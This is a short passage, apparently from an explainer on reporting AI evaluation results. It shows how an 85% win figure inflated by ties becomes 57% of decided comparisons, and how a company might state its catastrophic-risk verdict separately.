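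The third result changes most when rewritten, because the 85% was mostly ties and the model won only 57% of the comparisons that had a winner. The company could then add its verdict as a separate sentence: "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, mainly because the model cannot yet carry out long projects without help, and we will reconsider if that changes."
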